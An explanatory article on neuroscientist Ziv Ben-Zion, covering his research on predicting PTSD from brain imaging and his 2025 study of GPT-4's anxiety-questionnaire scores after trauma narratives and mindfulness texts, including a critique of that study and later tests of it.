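# Ziv Ben-Zion: from the neuroscience of PTSD to "state anxiety" in language models

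## Who is Ziv Ben-Zion, and where has he trained and worked?

Ziv Ben-Zion is a clinical neuroscientist at the University of Haifa in Israel, where he studies why some people develop post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) after a traumatic event and others recover. He also holds an adjunct post in psychiatry at the Yale School of Medicine. Almost everything he published before 2025 was about patients and volunteers. In March 2025, he and ten colleagues reported in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025) that traumatic stories raised GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire meant for people, and that mindfulness exercises partly lowered it. Ben-Zion (2025) wrote on the social network Bluesky that the team "took Chat-GPT to therapy". Fortune and The New York Times both covered the result within two weeks. Four of the first five press items on the website of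 his Haifa group, the Ben-Zion Resilience & Recovery Lab, are about chatbots, and the other, from Yale's news office, is about PTSD.

He regards the two subjects as connected. In *Why we need safeguards for emotionally responsive AI*, an opinion article in *Nature*, Ben-Zion (2025) wrote that in his work on stress he had seen how easily people react to small emotional cues, even ones they know are artificial. He gave the example of volunteers, who show measurable bodily responses to videos of computer-generated avatars expressing sadness or fear.

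PTSD is a psychiatric disorder that can follow an event such as a car crash, an assault or combat. People who have it suffer intrusive memories or flashbacks, avoid whatever reminds them of the event, think and feel more negatively than before, and remain on guard and easily startled. Clinicians diagnose it by asking about these symptoms. Drugs and psychotherapy, the usual treatments, do little for some patients, and treatment is easier when it begins early, according to The Jerusalem Post's *How to predict PTSD severity by brain connectivity patterns*.

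Much of Ben-Zion's career has gone into looking for neural markers of PTSD, which are measurable features of the brain that accompany the disorder or help to predict its course. Examples could include the size of a particular brain structure or the strength of its response to a frightening picture. The reason for the search, according to Ben-Zion, Simon and colleagues (2025) in *Connectome-Based Predictive Modeling of PTSD Development among Recent Trauma Survivors*, is that the symptoms patients report are only weakly linked to anything researchers can measure in the brain, which holds back treatments fitted to the individual. On the Association of American Universities website, Ben-Zion describes the aim as finding "something in the brain early on" that would help to predict who will get worse and who will recover.

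A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns to produce text by training on very large amounts of it, usually by predicting the next word over and over. Ben-Zion's team tested GPT-4, an LLM used in ChatGPT.

### Tel Aviv

Ben-Zion earned both his degrees at Tel Aviv University. According to the University of Haifa's *Dr. Ziv Ben-Zion*, a profile from shortly before he joined the staff there, he completed a B.Sc. in biology, psychology and neuroscience summa cum laude in 2015 and a Ph.D. in neuroscience in 2020. Talma Hendler supervised the doctorate. According to ScienceAbroad's *Ziv Ben-Zion, Ph.D*, he did it on a "direct" track, which does not require a master's degree first, at the university's Sagol Brain Institute and at Tel Aviv Sourasky Medical Center.

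His doctoral research examined the "neural and cognitive moderators" of PTSD symptom trajectories, meaning the brain and cognitive factors that influence how a person's symptoms change in the months after a traumatic event. Many survivors are distressed in the first weeks and most of them improve, so understanding the disorder requires explaining why some do not.

Studying this requires a longitudinal design, in which researchers examine the same people several times. Suppose a team scans patients who have had PTSD for ten years and finds that some brain structure is smaller than in healthy people. The structure may have been small before the trauma and made these people vulnerable, or it may have shrunk because of the illness or the drinking or medication that came with it. One scan cannot separate these possibilities. If the team instead scans people soon after the event, before anyone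 knows who will recover, and again later, it can at least establish whether the smaller structure or the chronic illness came first. In 2019, Ben-Zion and his colleagues published the protocol for a prospective MRI study of this kind in recent trauma survivors, and he has drawn on the resulting cohort ever since.

In the cohort work, he also learned to use several kinds of measurement together. Structural MRI shows the shape and volume of brain regions. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity, so researchers can see how a region responds while a person does a task. Ben-Zion's publications from the Tel Aviv years include papers on the anatomy of the brain after trauma, its response to reward and punishment, and cognitive flexibility, the ability to change one's thinking or actions when the situation changes. A 2019 paper with Hendler and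 others used a modified version of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. The researchers altered the game to provoke anger in a controlled way and then measured how angry people were. The GPT-4 study later used the same basic procedure of inducing a state and then measuring it.

Two psychiatrists, Arieh Shalev and Israel Liberzon, have worked on the trauma cohort with him since his first papers on it. The last author listed on a biomedical paper is usually the senior researcher. Shalev is last on the 2018 cognitive flexibility paper and the 2019 protocol. Liberzon is last on a 2021 paper that applied deep learning, a form of machine learning, to the survivors' fMRI scans, and on a 2023 paper about brain activity and recovery. Shalev, Liberzon and Hendler were all still his co-authors in 2025.

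### Yale

After his doctorate, Ben-Zion held a postdoctoral fellowship in Tel Aviv and then went to Yale as a Fulbright fellow. The date of the move is less certain than the rest of his record. The Org's *Ziv Ben-Zion*, an entry in an online directory of companies and their staff, gives it as July 2021, which fits with Yale co-authors first appearing on his publications in 2022.

His supervisors there were Ifat Levy, a professor of comparative medicine who runs the Decision Neuroscience Lab, and Ilan Harpaz-Rotem, a professor of psychiatry who runs the PTSD Research & Treatment Lab. Ben-Zion was also affiliated with the Clinical Neuroscience Division of the US Department of Veterans Affairs' National Center for PTSD. During these years he co-authored several studies of American veterans, including one that followed their symptoms during residential treatment for PTSD and for a year afterwards,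 and another on their mental health during the COVID-19 pandemic. In Tel Aviv he had mostly studied people at the start of the disorder, but his work at Yale also included treatment trials and people who had lived with PTSD for a long time.

Levy's field gave him a different set of tools. The University of Haifa lists reinforcement learning, decision-making, behavioural modelling and computational psychiatry among the subjects that he took up at Yale. Reinforcement learning, in this setting, is the mathematical description of how people learn from good and bad outcomes. In the simplest version a person has an expectation *V* about some choice, receives an outcome *r*, and then revises the expectation:

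new *V* = *V* + α(*r* − *V*)

The term in brackets is the surprise, and the learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the surprise changes the person's expectation. Someone who expects 10 points and gets none will expect 7 next time if their learning rate is 0.3, or 2 if it is 0.8. A researcher can watch someone make a few hundred choices, find the α that fits them best, and ask whether people with severe symptoms have unusual values, such as a much higher rate for losses than for gains. Computational psychiatry is the attempt to describe mental disorders with quantities like these as well as lists of symptoms.

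Ben-Zion and Levy reviewed part of this field in the *Annual Review of Psychology*, in an article on how the brain represents anticipated rewards and punishments. They discuss the theory of a "common currency". As Ben-Zion explained on Bluesky, the theory is that the brain encodes both kinds of outcome on a single scale, in similar regions, which would allow people to weigh a possible gain against a possible loss. The alternative is that separate circuits handle the two, and he and Levy drew on animal studies to help address that question. Ben-Zion had already compared trauma survivors' responses to reward and punishment in Tel Aviv, and his years at Yale gave him a more formal way of posing the question.

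Ben-Zion began working with a third Yale laboratory around 2023. Yale Daily News (2025) reports that he and Harpaz-Rotem contacted Dustin Scheinost, who works on brain imaging, and AJ Simon, a first-year doctoral student then on a trial period in Scheinost's laboratory. The two researchers wanted to extend their analysis of the trauma data, and Simon was keen to explore machine learning. Their collaboration led to the 2025 paper on predicting PTSD from patterns of connection across the whole brain.

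That paper came out on 10 March 2025, one week after the GPT-4 study. Of Ben-Zion's co-authors, only Harpaz-Rotem and Or Duek worked on both. Duek is a clinical psychologist who studies the effects of stress on individuals and communities, and has co-written many of Ben-Zion's PTSD papers since 2022. Tobias Spiller, the GPT-4 study's last-listed author, is the other person who links the two lines of research. The University of Zurich quoted him when it announced the GPT-4 results. He did not work on the whole-brain study, but he co-wrote earlier papers about the same trauma survivors. In 2022 he, Ben-Zion, Duek and others also published a machine-learning program that screens hospital patients for delirium using data that nurses routinely record. Hendler, Levy, Shalev and Liberzon, who between them had guided most of Ben-Zion's earlier research, did not co-write the GPT-4 study.

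### Haifa

Ben-Zion announced in February 2025 that he would join Haifa's School of Public Health, and he started there that October. Both the GPT-4 study and the *Nature* article therefore date from his time at Yale, although later accounts often link his work from that year to Haifa.

Ben-Zion is a senior lecturer at the University of Haifa, a rank that Israeli academics commonly translate as "assistant professor" for American readers. It is the second of four ranks, above lecturer and below associate and full professor. The university's faculty page, *Ben-Zion Ziv, Dr*, lists him as "Senior Lecturer (from 2025-2026)", while *Ziv Ben-Zion*, his speaker profile from the science conference Falling Walls, uses "Assistant Professor", as he does in English. Duek's academic website, *Epidemiology & Psychology*, lists his own post at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev as "Assistant Professor (Senior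 Lecturer)". Ben-Zion and Duek also both hold secondary appointments at Yale, as adjunct assistant professors of psychiatry.

Ben-Zion directs the Resilience & Recovery Lab at Haifa. The lab treats resilience as a process that can change over time, rather than something a person simply has or lacks. In its view, resilience is affected by biology, psychology, family, community, public institutions and government policy. This view is wider than the one behind his doctoral work, which looked for the causes of recovery mainly in the brain and in thinking, and it suits a school of public health. The lab also aims to help Israeli society cope with what its website calls "ongoing security challenges".

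The University of Haifa describes three directions of research. The first continues Ben-Zion's work with Levy on how the brain computes value and uncertainty, and how those computations relate to symptoms of stress and anxiety. In the second, he is looking for objective brain and behavioural markers that would separate two subtypes of PTSD with different biological mechanisms. The university does not name the subtypes, but a likely guess is that one centres on fear and the other on emotional pain, the two experiences that Ben-Zion, Basol and colleagues set out to tell apart in *Dissecting Fear and Emotional Pain in Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*. That paper has nineteen authors, including Spiller and most of the people Ben-Zion has worked with in Tel Aviv and at Yale.

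The third direction is AI, where his emphasis has moved from using chatbots to study human thinking towards the safety of the people who use them. According to the university's profile, which dates from before October 2025, he explores how LLMs learn and make decisions to gain insight into human cognition. *Ziv Ben-Zion*, a more recent profile on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, refers to AI safety in mental health, including the safeguards that chatbots need when they respond to emotion and as they increasingly act on their own. On his personal website, Ben-Zion lists the ethics of "emotionally responsive AI" alongside PTSD among his main interests.

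His awards include the Fulbright Postdoctoral Fellowship, a Career Development Leadership Award from the Anxiety and Depression Association of America, and a 2025 travel award from the Society of Biological Psychiatry. Yale also nominated him for the Blavatnik Regional Award for Young Scientists.

The Israel Science Foundation, the country's main public funder of basic research, provided the money to start the laboratory. In August 2025, Ben-Zion announced on Bluesky that he had won the foundation's Beresheet grant, which he put at about 7 million shekels, or roughly two million US dollars. The grant pays for a project called STRONG, on how people and communities recover from trauma. He plans to combine surveys with behavioural experiments and fMRI, and to use the results to guide interventions. The Tel Aviv cohort followed individual survivors, while STRONG will also study whole communities.

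## What did his research find about who develops PTSD?

Most people who experience trauma do not develop lasting PTSD. Ben-Zion and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on whole-brain connections, cite pooled data on emergency-department patients over the first year after trauma. About 64.5% had few symptoms throughout, and 16.9% had symptoms that faded. Symptoms were moderate in 6.7%, high in 6.5%, and came on late in the remaining 5.5%.

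Trauma survivors who have no symptoms in the first weeks usually stay well, but early symptoms are a poor guide to who will stay ill. Among people who meet the criteria for PTSD one month after the event, the disorder persists in only about 30%, according to Ben-Zion, Fine and colleagues (2019), in *Neurobehavioral moderators of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) trajectories*. In most of his work on trauma survivors, Ben-Zion has tried to distinguish this group from those who recover.

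### The Tel Aviv cohort

The 2019 paper describes the cohort's protocol. The team recruited civilians aged 18 to 65 who came to the emergency room of Tel Aviv Sourasky Medical Center after a car crash, an assault, a terror attack or a similar event. Staff phoned them 10 to 14 days later and invited those who already had the symptoms of PTSD and some who fell just short. The study excluded people with severe head injuries, existing chronic PTSD, a history of psychosis, current substance abuse or suicidal thoughts.

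Within a month of the trauma, each participant had a three-hour session of interviews, questionnaires and computerised tests of eleven mental abilities, such as working memory and sustained attention. A two-hour MRI session followed. Ben-Zion and colleagues planned to repeat everything at 6 and 14 months. They chose 14 months over 12 because symptoms can flare up around the anniversary of the event, and because they expected more than 90% of recoveries to have happened by then. The main outcome was the score on the Clinician-Administered PTSD Scale (CAPS), a structured interview. In its current version, the interviewer rates 20 symptoms from 0 to 4, for a total of 0 to 80.

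Between January 2015 and March 2020, the team reached 4,058 survivors by telephone and scanned 171 of them. Much of this narrowing was deliberate, because hardly any typical survivors would still have been ill at the end of the study. The cohort can therefore help explain why some people with bad early symptoms recover and others do not, but it is of little use for understanding survivors who feel fine at first and fall ill later. Most participants had also been in road accidents (88% in the 2025 paper).

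None of the participants had a brain scan from before the trauma. The researchers reasoned in their protocol that brain structure changes slowly, so an unusual structure one month after the event was probably there beforehand. That is reasonable for the size of a brain region but not for its activity, which changes from moment to moment. Participants were also free to seek treatment, because preventing it would have been unethical, but the researchers planned to record any treatment they had.

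Much of what follows depends on fMRI, which tracks blood oxygen by detecting slight differences in the magnetic properties of oxygen-rich and oxygen-poor blood. The Tel Aviv scanner took a picture of the whole brain every two seconds, so a ten-minute scan yields about 300 readings for each region. Researchers can look at how one region responds to a task, or calculate how closely the readings from two regions rise and fall together, which is called their functional connectivity. A correlation near 1 means the readings closely track each other, and one near 0 means they are unrelated. A high correlation does not show that nerve fibres join the regions or that one drives the other, since a third region could be driving both.

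### Flexible thinking, brain volume and reward

In *Cognitive Flexibility Predicts PTSD Symptoms* (2018), the earliest PTSD paper on his *Publications* page, Ben-Zion and his colleagues combined an observational study with an intervention. The Tel Aviv protocol measures cognitive flexibility with a test in which people connect scattered numbers in order, then alternate between numbers and letters (1, A, 2, B and so on). People who switch easily lose little time on the second part.

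Ben-Zion, Zeevi and colleagues (2020) reported in *Multi-domain potential biomarkers for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) severity* that cognitive flexibility soon after the trauma predicted how severe symptoms were a year later, and that improving it through a cognitive intervention was associated with better treatment outcomes. They suggest that flexible thinkers are better at telling threatening situations from neutral ones, and so at unlearning fear. The intervention matters to the argument because if flexibility merely accompanied mild illness, there would be no reason to expect training it to help. But training can help for other reasons too, and the association doesn't show whether greater flexibility led to better outcomes or the reverse.

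The 2020 paper reported a much wider search. The researchers studied 101 survivors within a month of trauma and assembled 251 candidate markers: 11 cognitive scores, 192 measurements of brain structure, and 48 of brain activity and connectivity while people looked at emotional faces. They sorted the survivors into two groups using questionnaires about PTSD, depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. One group was clearly worse off. They then looked for the markers that best distinguished the groups.

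The volume of the left entorhinal cortex, a region involved in memory, ranked first. Of the 31 people whose volume was below 1,449 cubic millimetres, 26 were in the more severe group. Of the other 70, 31 were in the more severe group and 39 in the milder one. Cognitive flexibility ranked second.

Even if none of the 251 markers were related to severity, about a dozen would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. When Ben-Zion and colleagues corrected for this, no marker differed significantly between the groups. They checked that their procedure gave similar groupings when run on only part of the sample, but they had no second sample to test it on. Because they took every measurement in the first month, the results concern how ill people were at that point, not who later recovered.

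Ben-Zion and his colleagues scanned participants' brains while they played a version of dominoes that required taking risks to win. The scans recorded brain activity as each player chose a move, waited, and learned the outcome. *Neural Responsivity to Reward versus Punishment Shortly after Trauma* (2021) reported that the brain's response to these outcomes soon after trauma was linked to later symptoms. The link seems to have been only with symptoms at the 14-month follow-up. In 2025 Ben-Zion and colleagues listed the paper among those that found no early brain-imaging predictor of severity at six months.

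### Testing other researchers' "biotypes"

A biotype is a subgroup of patients defined by biology rather than symptoms. In 2021 Jennifer Stevens and colleagues used data from AURORA, a large American study of trauma survivors, to sort people into biotypes by how their brains responded to threat, to reward, and to a task that required holding back a response. They found four groups in 69 people, and found three of them again in another 77. Survivors who reacted strongly to both threat and reward went on to have the most PTSD and anxiety.

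This finding was promising, and the Tel Aviv data were almost the only comparable set. In *Evaluating the Evidence for Brain-Based Biotypes of Psychiatric Vulnerability*, Ben-Zion, Spiller and colleagues (2023) tried to reproduce the finding in 130 survivors, using code and brain region definitions shared by the original team.

They also found four groups. According to Stein and Bomyea (2023), in *Replicating Predictive Cluster-Based Imaging Biotypes After Trauma*, an editorial in the same issue, three of these shared features with the American groups. One group, of 18 people, reacted strongly to both threat and reward, much like the high-risk group in the original study. But the four Tel Aviv groups did not differ in PTSD diagnosis, PTSD severity or anxiety at 6 or 14 months, and none of the ten comparisons was close to significant.

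Ben-Zion and colleagues also added a check that the original study lacked. Clustering programs will divide almost any data into groups, even when people vary smoothly and no real groups exist. So the researchers simulated data without groups and measured how often the program produced a division as clear as the one they had observed. It did so about 37% of the time (*p* = 0.371), so their four groups may not be real.

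This does not quite refute the American finding. The Tel Aviv study had no task for holding back a response, used a different reward task, and excluded people with an earlier diagnosis of PTSD, whom AURORA admitted. Stein and Bomyea thought the mismatch "perhaps unsurprising" for these reasons. They also pointed out that Stevens and colleagues had pooled their two samples when testing whether the groups predicted later symptoms, so that part of the result had never been replicated even within AURORA. With only 18 people in the key group, the Tel Aviv team could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, a marker would be of little use to a doctor if it stopped working when the hospital and the task changed somewhat.

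### Predicting symptoms from the whole brain

The 2025 study took a different approach. Ben-Zion remarked in Yale's account of it, on the Association of American Universities website, that PTSD researchers often study the amygdala, known for its part in fear, and the hippocampus, which is involved in memory. He and his colleagues instead used connectome-based predictive modelling, which starts from every connection in the brain and lets the data pick out the relevant ones. A connectome, here, is the full table of functional connectivity between regions. The method has five steps:

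1. Divide the brain into 268 regions and calculate the functional connectivity of every pair. This gives 35,778 connections per person. The team averaged each person's values over three scans from the first month: one at rest, one with the faces and one with the domino game.
2. Correlate each connection with symptom severity across people, allowing for age, sex and head movement.
3. Keep the connections that pass a threshold, here *p* < 0.05, and discard the rest.
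4. Add up the strengths of the surviving connections, so that each person has a single number *S*. In the usual version, connections that go with worse symptoms count as positive and those that go with milder symptoms as negative. Then fit a straight line, predicted severity = *a* + *bS*.
5. Apply the line to people who played no part in steps 2 to 4, and compare the predictions with their actual scores.

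The last step, testing the model on people who were not used to build it, makes the method credible. With more than 35,000 connections, many will pass the threshold by chance, and a line fitted through them will match the people it came from very well. It will fit new people only if some of the connections carry information about symptoms. The researchers divided the sample into ten parts, built the model on nine and predicted the scores in the tenth, repeating this until every participant had a prediction. They did this with 100 different random divisions. To see how well the method would do by chance, they also ran it 1,000 times with the symptom scores shuffled among the participants.

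They measured accuracy with Spearman's ρ, which compares the model's ranking of people with their true order. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one.

| Months after trauma | People | ρ | *p* | Kinds of symptom predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 162 | 0.18 | < 0.001 | Avoidance; negative mood and thinking |
| 6 | 136 | 0.03 | 0.39 | None |
| 14 | 133 | 0.24 | < 0.001 | Intrusive memories; heightened arousal |

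The one-month figure comes from scans and interviews done at about the same time, so only the 14-month figure is a forecast. It is more impressive for that reason, and because the researchers controlled for how severe each person's symptoms had been at one month. The scan therefore seems to add something to what a clinician could already have learned by asking.

The prediction failed at six months. Ben-Zion and colleagues suggest that symptoms are still changing at that point, and that chronic PTSD only becomes distinct and stable by about 14 months. They cite four earlier imaging papers that also found no predictor at six months, but this is weak support because all four drew on the same Tel Aviv survivors. Any oddity in this group's six-month scores would have affected all five analyses. Another slight difficulty is that the kinds of symptom the model could predict at one month were exactly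 those it could not predict at 14. The explanation may well be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and only a new cohort can test it.

Nearly all of the connections useful for prediction were weaker in people with worse symptoms: 701 of 715 at one month, and 1,374 of 1,377 for the 14-month prediction. The most informative connections at one month involved the front part of the default mode network (active when the mind turns inward), the salience network (which picks out what deserves attention), and regions for movement and touch. The 14-month prediction also drew on visual areas and the central executive network, which supports planning and control. The amygdala and hippocampus did not stand out, but this is not strong evidence against their importance, because both are small and the method gives them little weight among 268 regions.

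The result is not yet much use for an individual patient. A ρ of 0.24 means that the predicted ranking accounts for about 6% of the variation in the true one. Suppose a doctor scanned two survivors a month after their accidents and used the model to predict which would be worse off at 14 months. If the scores follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, the prediction would be right about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss. That is useful for choosing which networks to study next, but far too weak to decide who gets treatment. The model was also tested on people from the same hospital and scanner as the people whose data were used to build it, and accuracy often drops elsewhere.

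Clinics do not use this marker or any of the others from the cohort. Ben-Zion and colleagues described their markers in 2020 as only "potential biomarkers" without biological validation, and in 2025 they wrote that the field still lacked strong neural predictors.

### Fear and emotional pain

The predictions may be weak partly because patients with the same diagnosis and the same total score can have quite different symptoms. A model that predicts only the total does not distinguish between these patients. In *Dissecting Fear and Emotional Pain in Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, a 2026 paper in *Biological Psychiatry*, Ben-Zion and colleagues tried to separate patients' fear from what they call emotional pain, meaning feelings such as sadness, guilt and shame.

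The researchers first asked 838 people with probable PTSD to fill in a symptom checklist and rate their fear and emotional pain. 69% rated emotional pain as more impairing than fear, although theories of the disorder have traditionally centred on fear. The researchers then mapped which symptoms went together. Fear went with flashbacks, nightmares, distressing memories, a strong startle response, and avoidance of outside reminders such as places. Emotional pain went with loss of pleasure, negative beliefs and emotions, poor sleep and emotional reactivity.

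Next they returned to 162 recent survivors with one-month scans and used the connectome method to predict each set of symptoms at 14 months. It worked for the fear symptoms (ρ = 0.228, *p* < 0.001) and narrowly missed significance for emotional pain (ρ = 0.167, *p* = 0.055). The two figures are close, and a gap of that size could easily be chance, so the results don't show that brain scans can predict fear but not pain. The fear result also adds little to the earlier study, which had already predicted intrusive memories and heightened arousal at 14 months in the Tel Aviv survivors. The average fear prediction is no more accurate than the one for total symptoms, so splitting the disorder in two has not so far made the scans more informative.

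The finding about what patients feel is the better supported of the two, and a clinician could use it by asking patients what they feel, without a brain scan. Elsevier's press release, *Emotional pain not fear weighs more heavily on individuals with PTSD*, suggests that patients driven by fear may do best with exposure therapy, in which they gradually confront what they avoid, and that others may need treatment aimed at guilt, shame and negative beliefs about themselves. That is plausible, but neither part of the study compared treatments, and showing it would require a trial that matched patients to therapies by profile.

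## How did trauma research lead to testing a chatbot for anxiety, and what did the test show?

Three years before the GPT-4 study, Laban, Ben-Zion and Cross (2022) proposed in *Social Robots for Supporting Post-traumatic Stress Disorder Diagnosis and Treatment* that robots able to hold a conversation could help hospitals catch PTSD early. Emergency staff concentrate on physical injuries, and only 7% of trauma centres in one survey screened for the disorder. After a terror attack or an industrial accident, a robot could go from patient to patient, ask the 20 questions of a standard symptom checklist, and alert a psychiatrist to worrying scores. Other robots could work on remote military bases or in the homes of people who have trouble travelling.

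Laban and colleagues also thought that some survivors would tell a machine things they were ashamed to tell a doctor. In one study they cite, soldiers back from Afghanistan disclosed more symptoms to a virtual interviewer than on the official health form. But their whole argument drew on neighbouring fields, and as far as they knew, nobody had yet tried a social robot with trauma survivors.

The robots' role was to collect what patients said. Ben-Zion later became interested in how such accounts might change a machine's replies. In CTech's *No one knows what's going on between me and my ChatGPT*, an interview from 7 July 2025, he said he had begun exploring how AI responds to emotional content "about two years ago", or around mid-2023. By then, Eric Schulz's group at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen had written a paper he could build on.

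### Anxious text and biased answers

Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023), in *Inducing anxiety in large language models increases exploration and bias*, gave psychiatric tests to GPT-3.5, a predecessor of GPT-4. They had it write about 100 words on something that made it feel sad and anxious, something that made it feel happy and relaxed, or, as a neutral text, a fact it knew. They then put this text before each of the 21 items of an anxiety questionnaire. On a scale from 1 to 4, GPT-3.5 averaged 2.53 after the anxious texts, 2.03 after the neutral ones and 1.77 after the happy ones. A group of 300 people who took the questionnaire without any such text averaged 1.98.

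The texts also affected other tasks. In a game with two slot machines, GPT-3.5 won less after anxious texts than after happy ones, apparently because it spent more turns exploring and fewer on the machine that seemed better. The researchers also asked it questions that tempt a reader to rely on stereotypes. In one, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book a cab by phone, and the grandson is struggling with the app. When asked who was uncomfortable using the phone, a biased reader will pick the grandfather. GPT-3.5 gave more biased answers after anxious texts than after happy ones.

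The group later extended the work to twelve models, six of which answered the questionnaire consistently enough to use. In four of the six, biased answers became more common as the anxiety score rose. The exceptions were Claude-1 and GPT-4, the model Ben-Zion tested. When an anxious text changed one of GPT-4's answers, the change was usually towards the stereotype, but its bias did not increase with its anxiety score. Coda-Forno and colleagues speculated that the bias questions were in GPT-4's training data. They also found that models were generally least biased with no added text, and suggested that avoiding long introductory texts might be best.

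Kristin Witte, Akshay Jagadish and Schulz himself, all from this group, became co-authors of the GPT-4 study.

### The experiment on GPT-4

The questionnaire and the texts came from clinical practice. The questionnaire was the state scale of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory (STAI-s), which measures how anxious people feel at the moment. People rate 20 statements, such as "I am tense" and "I am worried", from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("very much so"), so totals range from 20 to 80. *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* classifies totals of 20 to 37 as no or low anxiety, 38 to 44 as moderate, and 45 or more as high. The researchers took these bands from a study of patients receiving eye injections.

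The first traumatic narrative was a first-person account of a military experience, of a kind used to train psychologists and psychiatrists. GPT-4 drafted four variations on it, about a car accident, an ambush, a natural disaster and an attack by a stranger, and two senior members of the team edited them. The relaxation texts came from mindfulness-based stress reduction, a programme that other researchers had tested in a randomised trial with veterans who had PTSD. The five versions were a basic one, one about bodily sensations, one about a sunset, one about a winter landscape, and one that GPT-4 wrote when the researchers asked for an exercise suited to chatbots. All of these texts were about 300 words long.

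The experiment was simple, and the team ran it without funding. Between November 2023 and March 2024, they sent prompts to the gpt-4-1106-preview version of GPT-4. They set its temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each word, to 0 so that the same prompt would get nearly the same answer every time. Each prompt contained an instruction, any narrative and exercise, and one item from the STAI-s. A complete questionnaire therefore took 20 prompts, and GPT-4 answered each item without seeing its earlier answers.

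The researchers presented each questionnaire item on its own as a baseline, after a traumatic narrative, and after a traumatic narrative followed by a relaxation text. They ran the baseline and each narrative five times, shuffling the order of the answer options, and ran each of the 25 combinations of narrative and relaxation text once. This produced 55 questionnaires, or 1,100 answers. As neutral controls, they replaced the narrative with a text on bicameral (two-chamber) legislatures and the relaxation text with a passage from a vacuum cleaner manual.

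The average score was 30.8 at baseline, 67.8 after the narratives and 44.4 after relaxation. Among the narratives, the accident had the smallest effect, with an average of 61.6, and the military story the largest, with 77.2. The text on legislatures raised the score less than any of the narratives did, and the manual lowered it less than any of the exercises. Relaxation undid a little under two-thirds of the rise:

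(67.8 − 44.4) / (67.8 − 30.8) = 23.4 / 37.0 ≈ 63%

The paper gives the mean score after the "sunset" exercise as 47.6, but the individual scores it lists average 52.0. Correcting this raises the overall average after relaxation to 45.3 and only lowers the share to 61%.

The exercises worked much better after some narratives than after others. In this table, the averages after relaxation come from the individual scores:

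| Narrative | After the narrative | After relaxation | Share of the rise undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 61.6 | 40.2 | 69% |
| Attack by a stranger | 63.6 | 39.2 | 74% |
| Ambush | 65.0 | 41.8 | 68% |
| Natural disaster | 71.4 | 43.6 | 68% |
| Military | 77.2 | 61.6 | 34% |

The military story was the original teaching text, and may simply have been more harrowing than the versions GPT-4 drafted. The exercise GPT-4 had written for chatbots was the most effective. The average score after it was 35.6, within the range for no or low anxiety.

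### What the questionnaire measured

Ben-Zion and his colleagues call "state anxiety" a metaphor for GPT-4's score and write that LLMs clearly cannot experience emotions as people do. Even as a metaphor, the term suggests that the stories put the model into some condition that the questionnaire then detected, but there is a simpler explanation.

An LLM produces text that is likely to follow what came before. In this test, GPT-4 was given a story in which "I" went through something terrible, then the statement "I am tense" and a choice of answers. The narrator would answer "Very much so". If a relaxation exercise comes between the story and the statement, the narrator has presumably calmed down a little, so a milder answer becomes more likely. A person filling in the form on the narrator's behalf would produce the same pattern without becoming anxious. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to answer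 about its "current state", but after a first-person story, that could easily mean the narrator's state.

The team could answer some of these doubts. They tried every order of the answer options and reworded the items to reduce the risk that the model was favouring the first option or repeating memorised answers. The neutral texts had little effect, so putting any 300 words before an item was not enough to change the answers much. Earlier work, including that of Coda-Forno and colleagues, had also found that GPT-4 answered anxiety questionnaires consistently.

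These checks are good evidence that the content of the stories changed the score, but they don't rule out that the model was answering as the narrator. If it was, its answers would also be consistent and hold up when the items were reworded, and it would have no reason to report anxiety after reading about legislatures. The text on legislatures presumably has no narrator, so it differed from the stories in more than its emotional content. A first-person account of an ordinary day would have been a better control. Telling the trauma stories in the third person would also have helped, because a chatbot used for support is usually responding to someone else's trauma. Coda-Forno and colleagues had already warned that this might differ from the first-person anxiety in their own experiment.

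Ben-Zion's explanation is similar. In Marketplace's *AI chatbots mimic human anxiety, study finds* (2025), he said that the models mimic human patterns because they learn from human text. He suggested that GPT-4 might recognise the exercises as mindfulness, which online sources describe as reducing anxiety. He added that the models weren't really becoming less anxious, because "they didn't really have anxiety".

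The score could still matter if it went with worse behaviour, such as prejudice or bad advice, but the study measured neither. The team had hypothesised that relaxation texts would reduce bias, and proposed inserting them into conversations as a cheaper alternative to retraining. However, they relied on the Schulz group's work for the link between anxiety and bias, and GPT-4 was one of the exceptions in that work. If models are least biased with no added text, a 300-word relaxation text about a winter landscape might even make them more biased.

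Some of the coverage reported effects that nobody had measured. Rogelberg (2025) wrote in Fortune's *ChatGPT gets ‘anxiety’ from violent user inputs* that ChatGPT "responded more objectively to users" after the exercises. She also wrote that, according to the researchers, its anxiety shows up as moodiness and racist or sexist answers. The experiment involved no users and did not measure objectivity or moodiness.

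The University of Zurich's press release, *ChatGPT on the Couch?*, may have contributed to the confusion. It states that negative content makes ChatGPT behave in a more racist or sexist way, without explaining that this finding came from an earlier study. It also names the vacuum cleaner manual as the control for the trauma stories, although the paper used the text on legislatures. The release does list the effect on performance among the open questions. On Marketplace, Ben-Zion attributed the bias finding to the earlier study, but he too described more bias as a general consequence of induced anxiety and did not mention that GPT-4 was an exception.

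### Later tests

In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026), Marc-André Schulz (not Eric Schulz) and Scheuber tested the simpler explanation that the chatbot was continuing the story. They reasoned that published writing already describes how people feel after trauma and after relaxation. If other LLMs can predict the result from the texts alone, the experiment cannot distinguish an anxiety-like state from this simpler explanation.

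Schulz and Scheuber showed the original study's texts to LLMs and asked what a person who had read them would score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, all from developers other than OpenAI, predicted the rise and the fall and their approximate size, but were less accurate about the scores for individual texts. All three responded that they were unfamiliar with the study, but Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge that a model may have absorbed information in training that it cannot recall when asked.

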